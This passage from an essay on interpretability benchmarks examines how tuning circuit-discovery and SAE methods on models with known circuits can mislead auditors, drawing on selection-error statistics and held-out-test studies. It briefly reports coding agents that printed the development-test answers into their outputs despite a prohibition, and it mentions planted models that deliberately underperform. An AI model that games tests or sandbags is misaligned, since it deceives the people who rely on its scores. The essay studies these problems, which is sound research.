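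Most of the other cases show unstable rankings. EAP rose from last place on InterpBench to third when researchers changed one of the 16 models and the details of scoring. Pearson and colleagues didn't tune any of the seven fault-localisation methods in their main comparison, and the ranking still changed on real bugs. The harm in the table's first row is hypothetical, because Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC with both kinds of ablation and reported both. A developer who trusted the compiled models would have caused it.

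Causal discovery is harder to classify. Nobody seems to have set out to exploit growing variances, but researchers judged methods on these simulations for years, which may have favoured methods that exploited them.

An experiment on tabular data shows both a Goodhart effect and real progress. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents repeatedly rewrite a program that fits a predictive model to a table and prints a description of that model. The predictions had to be accurate, and the description had to be clear enough for a language model to work out the fitted model's behavior from it alone. Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests of clarity, used 43 during development and held back the other 157.

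Some of the agents' programs did well on the 43 development tests and much worse on the rest. Many of these programs printed the answers to the development tests in their descriptions, although the prompt prohibited this. Among the remaining programs, scores on the two sets of tests were strongly correlated (r = 0.65). Because this correlation excludes the suspected cheats, it doesn't show that a developer could safely have picked the program with the highest development score.

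Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the best programs to four data-analysis agents. GPT-4o scored the agents' work on 13 real datasets against analyses by human experts, and the agents' average scores rose by 8% to 73%. Recommending two existing software packages to the agents instead made little difference. Optimising for the tests had therefore produced useful tools as well as cheats, and the held-out tests helped to distinguish them.

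### The argument that tuning misleads audits

The argument that tuning on a small suite misleads auditors has five premises:

1. Circuit-discovery methods have adjustable parts.
2. Developers choose among the options by their scores on the suite.
3. The suite's models have features that audited models lack.
4. Some options profit from those features.
5. Auditors rely on the resulting ranking.

Circuit-discovery methods can be adjusted, and four settings alone gave 36 variants of EAP-IG. But most methods have few settings and don't have access to the labels, so they can't memorise the circuits.

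This is a good reason to expect modest selection error, but the construction gap could still be large. Zero ablation is only one setting, but choosing it because it worked on compiled models would have made ACDC perform much worse on IOI.

There is also good evidence that developers choose by score, even for methods that learn nothing from labels. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* used validation data to choose how to turn EAP's and EAP-IG's edge scores into circuits. The options were two construction procedures, each using either raw or absolute scores. The choice of training data can depend on scores too. *Introspection Adapters* reports most results for the version that did best overall, which was trained on six categories of planted behaviour. For models that deliberately underperform, the researchers used a version trained on seven, after finding that examples of such underperformance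 improved the results.

However, developers have reasons other than scores for their choices. Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG to solve a problem they understood, and they had reason to expect the solution to work in other networks. The best-known competition also put little pressure on developers to fit known circuits, because the entries that Arad and colleagues describe competed on faithfulness in ordinary language models. The main danger there was the metric gap.

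The evidence that suites have unrealistic features is strongest for planted models. *The Model Organism Lottery* describes 54 small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a fixation on submarines. The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that it appeared about equally often in each version.

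Some versions were still much easier to read than others with four white-box tools, and the easiest version changed from quirk to quirk. Six of the seven recipes added the quirk after the model's ordinary training. The seventh mixed examples of the quirk into the last part of that training, where they made up less than 2.5% of the data. Models made with the seventh recipe were usually the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. Mixing in unrelated data, which had weakened the traces in Minder and colleagues' study, didn't consistently make the quirks harder to find.

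An unrealistic suite can still rank methods correctly. If artificially planting a quirk makes it 20 points easier to find with every tool, the scores are too high but the ranking is right. The main finding of *The Model Organism Lottery* is about how readable the models are. It doesn't show that the best tool on one kind of model is a poor choice on another. AuditBench provides better evidence of that, because its ranking of tools changed with the training recipe.

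Some options do score better because of a suite's peculiarities, as zero ablation did on compiled models and mutation-based methods did on artificial bugs. But tuning does harm overall only if these false gains outweigh the real ones. A shared suite also exposes methods that don't work at all. *Pando* is a set of more than 720 models trained to make decisions by following known decision trees. Some also learned to explain their decisions, truthfully or not. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, agents using gradient-based tools predicted new decisions better than agents that saw only inputs and outputs. Agents using other interpretability tools struggled to do better than the agents without tools. Failure even on models like these counts against a tool unless there is a good explanation, such as the small gradients that may account for EAP's low score on InterpBench.

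The least certain premise is that auditors rely on the rankings. None of the audits described so far used a circuit-discovery method, so a misleading ranking of these methods could hardly have affected them. This may change, since *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a library whose expected users include engineers who want to base a safety audit on a model's actual mechanism.

Auditors would have to compare a flawed benchmark ranking with what they would use without one. The paper on *CircuitKIT* points out that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, and that each software repository fixes its own ablation, so published results aren't comparable. Without a shared suite, an auditor would have to choose from papers in which each team picked its own tasks and ablation. Those teams can also tune their methods to those choices, and readers are less likely to notice. This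 is a strong argument for keeping shared suites, but it doesn't justify treating first place as proof that a method works on ordinary models.

### Furman's dilemma

Better models with known circuits would weaken the argument, because they would have fewer features that audited models lack. Zach Furman and an InterpBench author debated online how much such models could weaken it.

Furman had warned that interpretability researchers can't copy the habits of AI capabilities researchers. Public benchmarks quickly expose bad ideas about capabilities, but no score shows that someone has understood a network, so interpretability researchers have to design their own safeguards against fooling themselves. Furman's example was *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which applied standard neuroscience techniques, including ablation, to a simple computer chip. The results looked plausible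 but didn't capture how the chip works.

The InterpBench author replied that the same study recommends testing methods on complex systems whose workings are known. On this view, researchers mainly need to make a model with known workings realistic enough. That was the idea behind InterpBench, and its author still thought a better-executed version could lead to progress.

Furman agreed that this was a valuable direction, but pointed out that researchers who train a model realistically don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected. If they instead force it to learn a particular algorithm, they have to worry about whether the algorithm and the training method are realistic. Furman didn't consider the problem unsolvable, but concluded that researchers can't naively try to "make number go up" on InterpBench as they can on a test of general knowledge.

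Gupta and colleagues present their SIIT models as a way around this dilemma because, they say, the models combine the known circuit of a compiled model with the realistic weights of a naturally trained one. But the models' very small gradients show that other things a method uses can be unrealistic even when the weights are realistic.

A network that only removes duplicates from a list may have realistic weights, but its algorithm can still be unrealistic, because a language model would have to remove duplicates using components that also serve many other tasks.

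InterpBench is right that the gap can narrow, since SIIT models are closer to trained networks than compiled models are. But nobody has yet made a large model that is both realistic and fully understood, and Gupta's experience suggests that SIIT won't easily produce one. Planted models avoid part of the dilemma by giving up a known algorithm.

### Testing whether gains carry over

The most direct test of the argument would be to tune a circuit-discovery method on models with known circuits and measure how much of the gain carries over to ordinary models. No published study appears to have done this.

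The closest experiment concerns SAEs. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, David Chanin describes asking Claude to improve SAEs on a single synthetic model with about 16,000 known features. Performance was measured by F1, which here is how accurately an SAE detects the true features. The best existing design scored 0.88. Claude raised this to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin. A simple classifier trained on the right answers also scored 0.97.

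The results on real language models are much less clear. Claude's most original change has the SAE correct its first estimate of which features are present. The correction strength that worked best on the synthetic model "seems to break on LLMs", and Chanin couldn't distinguish the effect of weaker corrections from noise. Properly testing one change can cost more than $1,000. Chanin suspects that Claude partly overfitted to the one synthetic model, but still thinks some of the other changes are almost certainly improvements.

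This case also shows why models with known features are useful. With more than three rounds of correction, the SAE accounted for more of the variation in the activations but seemed to track the true features less well. On an ordinary language model, where nobody knows the true features, a developer could easily have mistaken the better fit for progress.

Introspection adapters provide a second partial test, because their developers trained them on planted models and then tried them on other kinds of models. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool, so the gain carried over to models planted in other ways.

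But the benefit of further training carried over less well. In experiments with a smaller model, *Introspection Adapters* measured how often the adapter made a model describe its planted behaviour correctly as the training set grew from one category of behaviour to seven. On unseen behaviours from the training categories, the rate rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. A developer who tested only on the training categories would have kept seeing progress after it had stopped on AuditBench.

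The researchers also tested behaviours that were in the model before they trained the adapter on it, which is closer to auditing an ordinary model. The adapter described two such behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers planted the same behaviours afterwards. The adapter also often reported behaviours from its own training set when applied to the original language model, which had no planted behaviours, and an auditor could waste a lot of time on these false reports.

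For circuit discovery, a direct test could use the 36 variants of EAP-IG. Researchers would fix a default variant in advance, divide InterpBench's models into groups of related models, and find the variant that performs best on some of the groups. They would then compare that variant with the default on the remaining groups and on ordinary language models.

They would need a metric that works for both kinds of model, such as CMD. They should calculate it with several kinds of ablation, so that no variant scores best just because it uses the same ablation as the metric. They should also calculate it with random subsets of the components outside each circuit ablated, as the commenter on Drori's post suggested.

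The results might look like this, with lower scores being better:

| Models | Default | Winner | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench, used for tuning | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| InterpBench, held out | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary language models | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

In this invented example, selection error accounts for 0.02 of the improvement on the tuning models. Most of the gain carries over to other InterpBench models, but tuning made the method measurably worse than the default on language models. If the winner had scored 0.07 on language models, tuning on the suite would have been worthwhile despite its unrealistic features.

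The researchers should also tune a second copy on some language models and test it on others. If even that copy didn't beat the default, there was probably little to gain from tuning, so the InterpBench winner's failure to improve would be weak evidence about the suite. Repeating the experiment with different groups of models would show whether the result depended on one unlucky winner. These experiments should take less compute than the equivalent test for SAEs, because EAP-IG needs only a few runs of an existing model, while most changes to an SAE's design require training a new SAE.

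## How many known models a ranking needs and how varied they must be

Before running such an experiment, researchers would have to decide how many known models to use and how different to make them. The same two choices limit what any existing ranking can show. Standard formulas give rough answers if researchers can estimate how much a method's score varies from model to model.

A standard deviation of 0.10 in edge AUROC is a reasonable guess. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, the middle half of the winning configuration's scores on the 16 held-out models ran from 0.841 to 0.980, which is about the range expected from a normal distribution with that standard deviation.

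### Telling two methods apart

When two methods run on the same n models, the important number is s, the spread of the differences between their scores on each model. The average difference has a standard error of s/√n. It is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap d has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.80 in all. Solving d = 2.80s/√n for n gives

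n ≈ 7.85 s²/d².

The table assumes that s is 0.10.

| True gap | Models needed for 80% power | Right order with 16 models | Significant with 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 | almost always | 98% |
| 0.05 | 31 | 98% | 52% |
| 0.02 | 196 | 79% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 785 | 66% | 7% |

The 16 models in the InterpBench ranking are enough to detect a large gap between two methods, but not a gap of 0.02. With a true gap of 0.02, the better method comes out ahead 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The difference is rarely significant, and when it is, the measured gap is at least 0.049, about two and a half times the true gap.

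Picking the better of the two methods takes less evidence than proving that they differ. At a gap of 0.02, 68 models are enough to pick the better method 95% of the time, and the other method would be only 0.02 worse.

Similar methods are easier to compare because they tend to do poorly on the same models. If each method's scores have a spread of σ and the two sets of scores have correlation r, then s = σ√(2(1 − r)). With σ = 0.10, a correlation of 0.5 gives the s of 0.10 used in the table. Two versions of EAP-IG might have a correlation of 0.8, which would lower s to 0.063 and reduce the number of models needed for a gap of 0.05 from 31 to 13.

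Comparing more methods increases the number of models needed. Five methods make ten pairs, and the simplest correction for ten tests lowers the significance level for each from 5% to 0.5%. Detecting a gap of 0.05 then takes 53 models, and detecting a gap of 0.02 takes 333.

All these figures assume that the differences are roughly bell-shaped. In practice, the result may depend on a few hard models, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and many of InterpBench's circuits are easy to find. A ranking could therefore need more models than these figures suggest.

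### Models that share a circuit

The formula also assumes that every model is an independent test. If n models fall into equal groups of m related models, they are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the correlation between the gaps that two related models show between the methods. At 0, models in the same group are no more alike than any others. At 1, they always show the same gap, so each group counts as one model.

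Of InterpBench's models, 56 share just eight circuits, which makes seven models per circuit on average.

| ρ | Effective number of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 |

No published study appears to have estimated ρ for circuit-discovery methods. Researchers could estimate it from scores on individual models by checking whether the gap between two methods' scores varies less among models with the same circuit than among models with different circuits.

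Unequal groups reduce the effective number of models further, and InterpBench's groups are probably very unequal because so many of its programs apply one fixed function to each item in a list. Suppose that 42 of the 56 models shared one circuit and the other 14 came in pairs. With a ρ of 0.5, a plain average over the 56 would be only about as precise as an average over 3.4 independent models, because a single circuit would dominate it. Averaging within each circuit first, and then across the eight circuits, would raise this to about 11. Benchmark organisers could do this with scores they already have.

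The 16 models in the published ranking have the same weakness, since at least nine of them have a circuit with a single edge. If those nine had a ρ of 0.5 and the other seven were independent, the 16 would provide about as much information as five independent models. The chance of correctly ordering two methods with a true gap of 0.02 would then fall from 79% to 67%.

### Picking the best of many variants

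Selection error arises even when every model is independent. If a variant's scores have a spread of 0.10 across 16 models, its average score has a standard error of 0.025. Suppose a developer tries 46 variants, the number of configurations in Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), and that all are equally good and have independent errors. The largest of the 46 errors averages about 2.2 standard errors, so the winner looks about 0.055 better than it is.

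Real variants are not independent. If a suite happens to contain models that suit EAP-IG, every version of EAP-IG benefits, and that shared luck can't decide which version wins. When the errors of any two variants have a correlation of r, the expected overestimate shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r):

| Variants tried | Independent | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
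| 36 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| 46 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| 828 | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.025 |

The last row matches the number of combinations of configuration and training settings that GCL's developers could have tried. Going from 46 variants to 828 adds less to the overestimate than going from one to six.

There is good evidence of such correlation in image classification. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.6, which would lower the overestimate for 46 variants from 0.055 to about 0.035. Mania and colleagues also found that models produced by automatic searches over settings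 were highly similar.

Variants of a circuit-discovery method that differ only in the number of steps are probably just as similar, but variants that use different kinds of ablation can be much less similar, as ACDC's scores on compiled models showed.

Tuning can still improve a method despite selection error. If the true quality of the 46 variants also has a spread of 0.025, the winner will look about 0.078 better than the average variant, and half of that lead will be real. A developer can keep the real improvement and avoid overstating it by reporting the winner's score on new models of the same kind.

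A developer who looks at the scores before designing the next variant can overfit faster. For k variants fixed in advance and n test cases, the worst error in the scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). Mania and colleagues point out that an adaptive strategy can raise this to √(k/n). For example, a developer could try many nearly random variants, keep the ones that happen to score above average, and combine them so that their small chance gains add up.

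### Limiting what developers learn from scores

Theorists have designed ways to slow this down by releasing less information. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed Thresholdout, a procedure that controls an analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst can use the training data freely. For each result the analyst submits, Thresholdout compares its value on the two datasets. If the values are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst gets the held-out value with random noise added. The analyst can check a huge number of results without overfitting the held-out data, provided that most of them agree on the two datasets.

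Dwork and colleagues also prove a simpler result. If an analyst's choice takes b bits to describe, a misleading outcome is at most 2^b times as likely as for a choice made beforehand. Choosing one of 46 variants therefore multiplies the risk by at most 46. With 16 models, the average score of a variant fixed in advance is too high by 0.10 or more about once in 31,000 cases. Choosing the best of 46 raises this to at most once in about 700. The result doesn't usefully limit the risk of an overestimate of 0.05 or more, because the probability for a fixed variant is 2.3%, and 46 times that is more than 100%.

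*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a competition leaderboard that releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by some margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score, so participants can't climb by exploiting small random fluctuations. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the leaderboard's error after k submissions is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), where n is the number of test examples.

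With 46 submissions and 16 models, this expression equals 0.62, so the guarantee has no practical value. Ignoring constant factors, reducing it to 0.05 would take about 31,000 models. The bound covers the worst case, including participants who deliberately attack the leaderboard, and the error would be much smaller with honest developers. But on a suite this small, the leaderboard would need a margin of about 0.05 to exclude improvements due to chance, and that margin would also hide most real improvements.

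A research field also resembles a participant with many accounts, because teams can read each other's published scores. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### What re-tests of ImageNet and Kaggle found

Experience with large test sets suggests that such precautions are often unnecessary. By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, for almost a decade, and had often tuned on the test images themselves. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedures to collect 10,000 new test images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

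Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images, but the classifiers' ranking hardly changed. The classifiers with the highest scores tended to lose the least. Each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. If reuse of the old images had caused the drop, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because their designers had had the most chances to tune.

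Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. Selection error was therefore small. The counterpart of the construction gap was large, but it affected all the classifiers similarly. Mania and colleagues cite a re-test of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that found no overfitting either.

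A broader check came from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part, on which participants see their scores during the competition, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

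The exceptions are more relevant to benchmarks of known models. Several of the competitions with large gaps had small public test sets, of 90, 209 and 400 examples. Another had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity in its test set, but Roelofs and colleagues point out that they came from only seven people. By the formula for related models, a correlation of 0.1 between recordings from the same person would make the 4,000 recordings equivalent to about 69 independent examples. The organisers also put different people in the public and private parts, which is like tuning methods on some circuits and testing them on others.

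All of these test sets are larger than InterpBench. For a typical ImageNet classifier, the standard error on the original 50,000 images is about 0.2 percentage points, so picking the best of 46 equally good and independent classifiers would exaggerate its accuracy by only 0.4 points. With 16 known models, the equivalent exaggeration is 5.5 points.

The classifiers' accuracies on the original ImageNet images also ranged widely, from below 40% to 83%, which makes their order easy to preserve. Near the top, where the differences were small, the order changed. The classifier that ranked first on the old images came third on the new ones, and the one that had ranked fourth came first. Circuit-discovery methods often score as close together as those two classifiers did.

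Most importantly, both studies used new examples from nearly the same source. The equivalent for InterpBench would be to train another batch of transformers with SIIT and score the methods again. This would be worth doing, but it would measure selection error, not the construction gap. A large sample does not protect against that gap, as the case of the 2,995 artificial software bugs showed. Roelofs and colleagues similarly suggest that, in machine learning generally, differences between test data and real data may be a more pressing problem than reusing test data.

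Reusing a benchmark can do more damage when its answers have leaked. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older Codeforces programming problems but none of ten recent ones. InterpBench's circuits are also public, and a coding agent that saw them in training could build what it memorized into a new circuit-discovery method.

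### More kinds of model

Another formula gives the benefit of variety. Suppose the true gap between two methods varies with a standard deviation of τ from one kind of generator (the procedure that makes the known models) to another, and with a standard deviation of σ among models from the same generator. For n models divided evenly among G kinds of generator, the variance of the error is

τ²/G + σ²/n.

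The table uses τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.10. Its last column gives the gap the suite would detect 80% of the time.

| Suite | Standard error | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 16 models of one kind | 0.056 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 models of one kind | 0.050 | 0.14 |
| 16 models of eight kinds | 0.031 | 0.09 |
| 40 models of eight kinds | 0.024 | 0.07 |
| 40 models of 40 kinds | 0.018 | 0.05 |

Sixteen models from eight kinds of generator are better than 1,000 from one kind. A suite with only one kind contains no information about τ, the variation between kinds, so its developers could calculate only the variation among models of that kind. With 1,000 models, they would report a standard error of about 0.003 when the true figure is 0.05.

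The 0.05 is only an illustration, and τ could be much larger for some choices. Switching to zero ablation raised ACDC's edge AUROC by an average of 0.56 on the two compiled models but lowered it by an average of 0.19 on the three language-model tasks. Those two averages alone would imply a τ of about 0.5. This is an extreme case, and the comparisons used different losses, but it shows that results from only one kind of model can be very misleading.

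Even a suite with many kinds gives a reliable answer only if the audited models resemble them. The formula estimates the average gap across a population of kinds, assuming the suite is a random sample from it. An auditor has one particular model, and the gap on that model may differ from the average. If one method has a true average advantage of 0.05 and τ is 0.05, it will do better on 84% of new kinds. With a true average advantage of 0.02, this falls to 66%. Adding generators to the suite doesn't raise either percentage, because the remaining uncertainty is about how the methods compare on the audited model.

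The assumption of a random sample is also false, because researchers build the generators they know how to build, and all of them produce models simple enough to have a known circuit. If audited models lie outside that population, as large language models may, no formula based on the suite can estimate how wrong the ranking is.

### What the existing suites vary

The most useful differences between kinds of model are those that could change which method ranks first. The program matters because some methods may work better on long chains of steps than on single steps. Circuit size affects how sparse the correct answers are, and architecture affects what a gradient or an ablation measures. The training recipe can have side effects such as very small gradients. In a model that performs several tasks, a component can be active for reasons unrelated to the task being studied. In superposition,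 a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so ablating one component may disturb several features.

| | TracrBench | InterpBench | MIB | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known circuits | 121 models | 86 models | one model | none |
| Programs or behaviours | Varied, mostly simple | Varied, with many duplicate circuits | A few tasks | 14 behaviours |
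| Circuit size | Varied | Varied, mostly small | Mostly unknown | Unknown |
| Architecture | Sizes vary | Sizes vary | Four model families | Mainly one model |
| Training recipe | Compiled, no training | Two versions of SIIT | Ordinary training | Four recipes |
| Several tasks per model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Superposition | No | Little or none | Probably | Probably |

The models in suites with many known circuits differ mainly in program and size, while the suites with realistic models have almost no known circuits. Even the variety of programs is limited. Thurnherr and Scheurer measured a program's difficulty by its number of RASP functions. Most programs in TracrBench have between three and ten, although the longest has 43.

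Gupta and colleagues suggest making each model implement many circuits, which would be more realistic and produce many more models without new programs. Twenty programs, for example, can form 1,140 sets of three. But each program would appear in 171 of those sets, so the models would be closely related. The effective sample size would depend much more on the 20 programs than on the 1,140 models, so the main benefit would be realism.

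SIIT can also add some variety with little extra effort. InterpBench chose the weight of the strictness loss separately for each task, with values from 0.4 to 10, but one could train the same program with several weights and stopping points. If the ranking changed across the resulting models, it would depend on the training settings. These models would still be similar, though, and would add much less variety than models from a new kind of generator.

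### Holding out, hiding and renewing models

Developers can guard against a construction gap most directly by tuning on models from some generators and testing on models from others they have never used. This split is stricter than the one GCL's developers used, which kept related models together but included only models from SIIT.

Such a test is imprecise when there are few generators. Suppose a suite has eight kinds with five models each, and developers tune on six kinds and test on two. With the same values of τ and σ as before, the test has a standard error of 0.047, so it would detect only severe harm. Developers could instead leave out each kind in turn and retune each time. This uses all the data, but it tests the tuning procedure rather than any one variant, since a different variant may win each round. Once developers change their methods in response to the results, the held-out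 kinds are no longer unseen.

Organisers can also keep models private. This would go further than MIB, which hides prompts but uses the same language models for public and private tests. Secrecy would be easier to maintain than in most AI benchmarks, because organisers could run developers' code on their own computers without sharing the hidden models. Someone who tests a commercial chatbot, by contrast, has to send it the questions, and the company could store them.

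*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses secrecy as a game between an evaluator and a developer who wants a high score. If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer has no reason to prepare for any others. But if the evaluator draws a hidden task at random, the developer's best strategy is to do well on every task the developer thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

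A hidden suite could therefore encourage developers to make methods that work on many kinds of model, but only if they believe the suite might contain many kinds. If developers know that the organisers can only build SIIT transformers, they will still prepare only for those.

Secrecy also protects less as the evaluator reveals more tasks. In the basic version of the game, Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the harm from specialisation. The limit grows in proportion to m/(m + F), where F is the number of tasks that exist and m is the number revealed so far. If 100 tasks exist and each round reveals five, the limit reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows this growth but makes the scores noisier. Drawing new tasks from the same range doesn't solve the problem, because the developer gradually learns the range. The evaluator has to keep adding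 kinds of task that were missing.

Complete secrecy would make the results hard to trust. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* recommends hiding the test content but publishing the design, as the College Board does with the SAT, an American university entrance exam. This split is hard to apply to known models because the generator is part of the design but also produces the quirks that a developer could exploit. One compromise would be to publish each generator after its round, so that others can check the models, and to use at least one unpublished generator in the next round.

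Training new models from an existing generator takes fairly little computing. Gupta and colleagues usually needed one to eight hours on a single graphics card for each model. But many attempts fail, and GCL's developers got only eight usable models from 30 new programs. At that success rate, 200 usable models would take about 750 attempts, or between 750 and 6,000 hours of computing. A well-funded benchmark could afford that, but the new models would all be of the same kind. Adding a different kind would require a new kind of generator, and developing one is a research project in itself.
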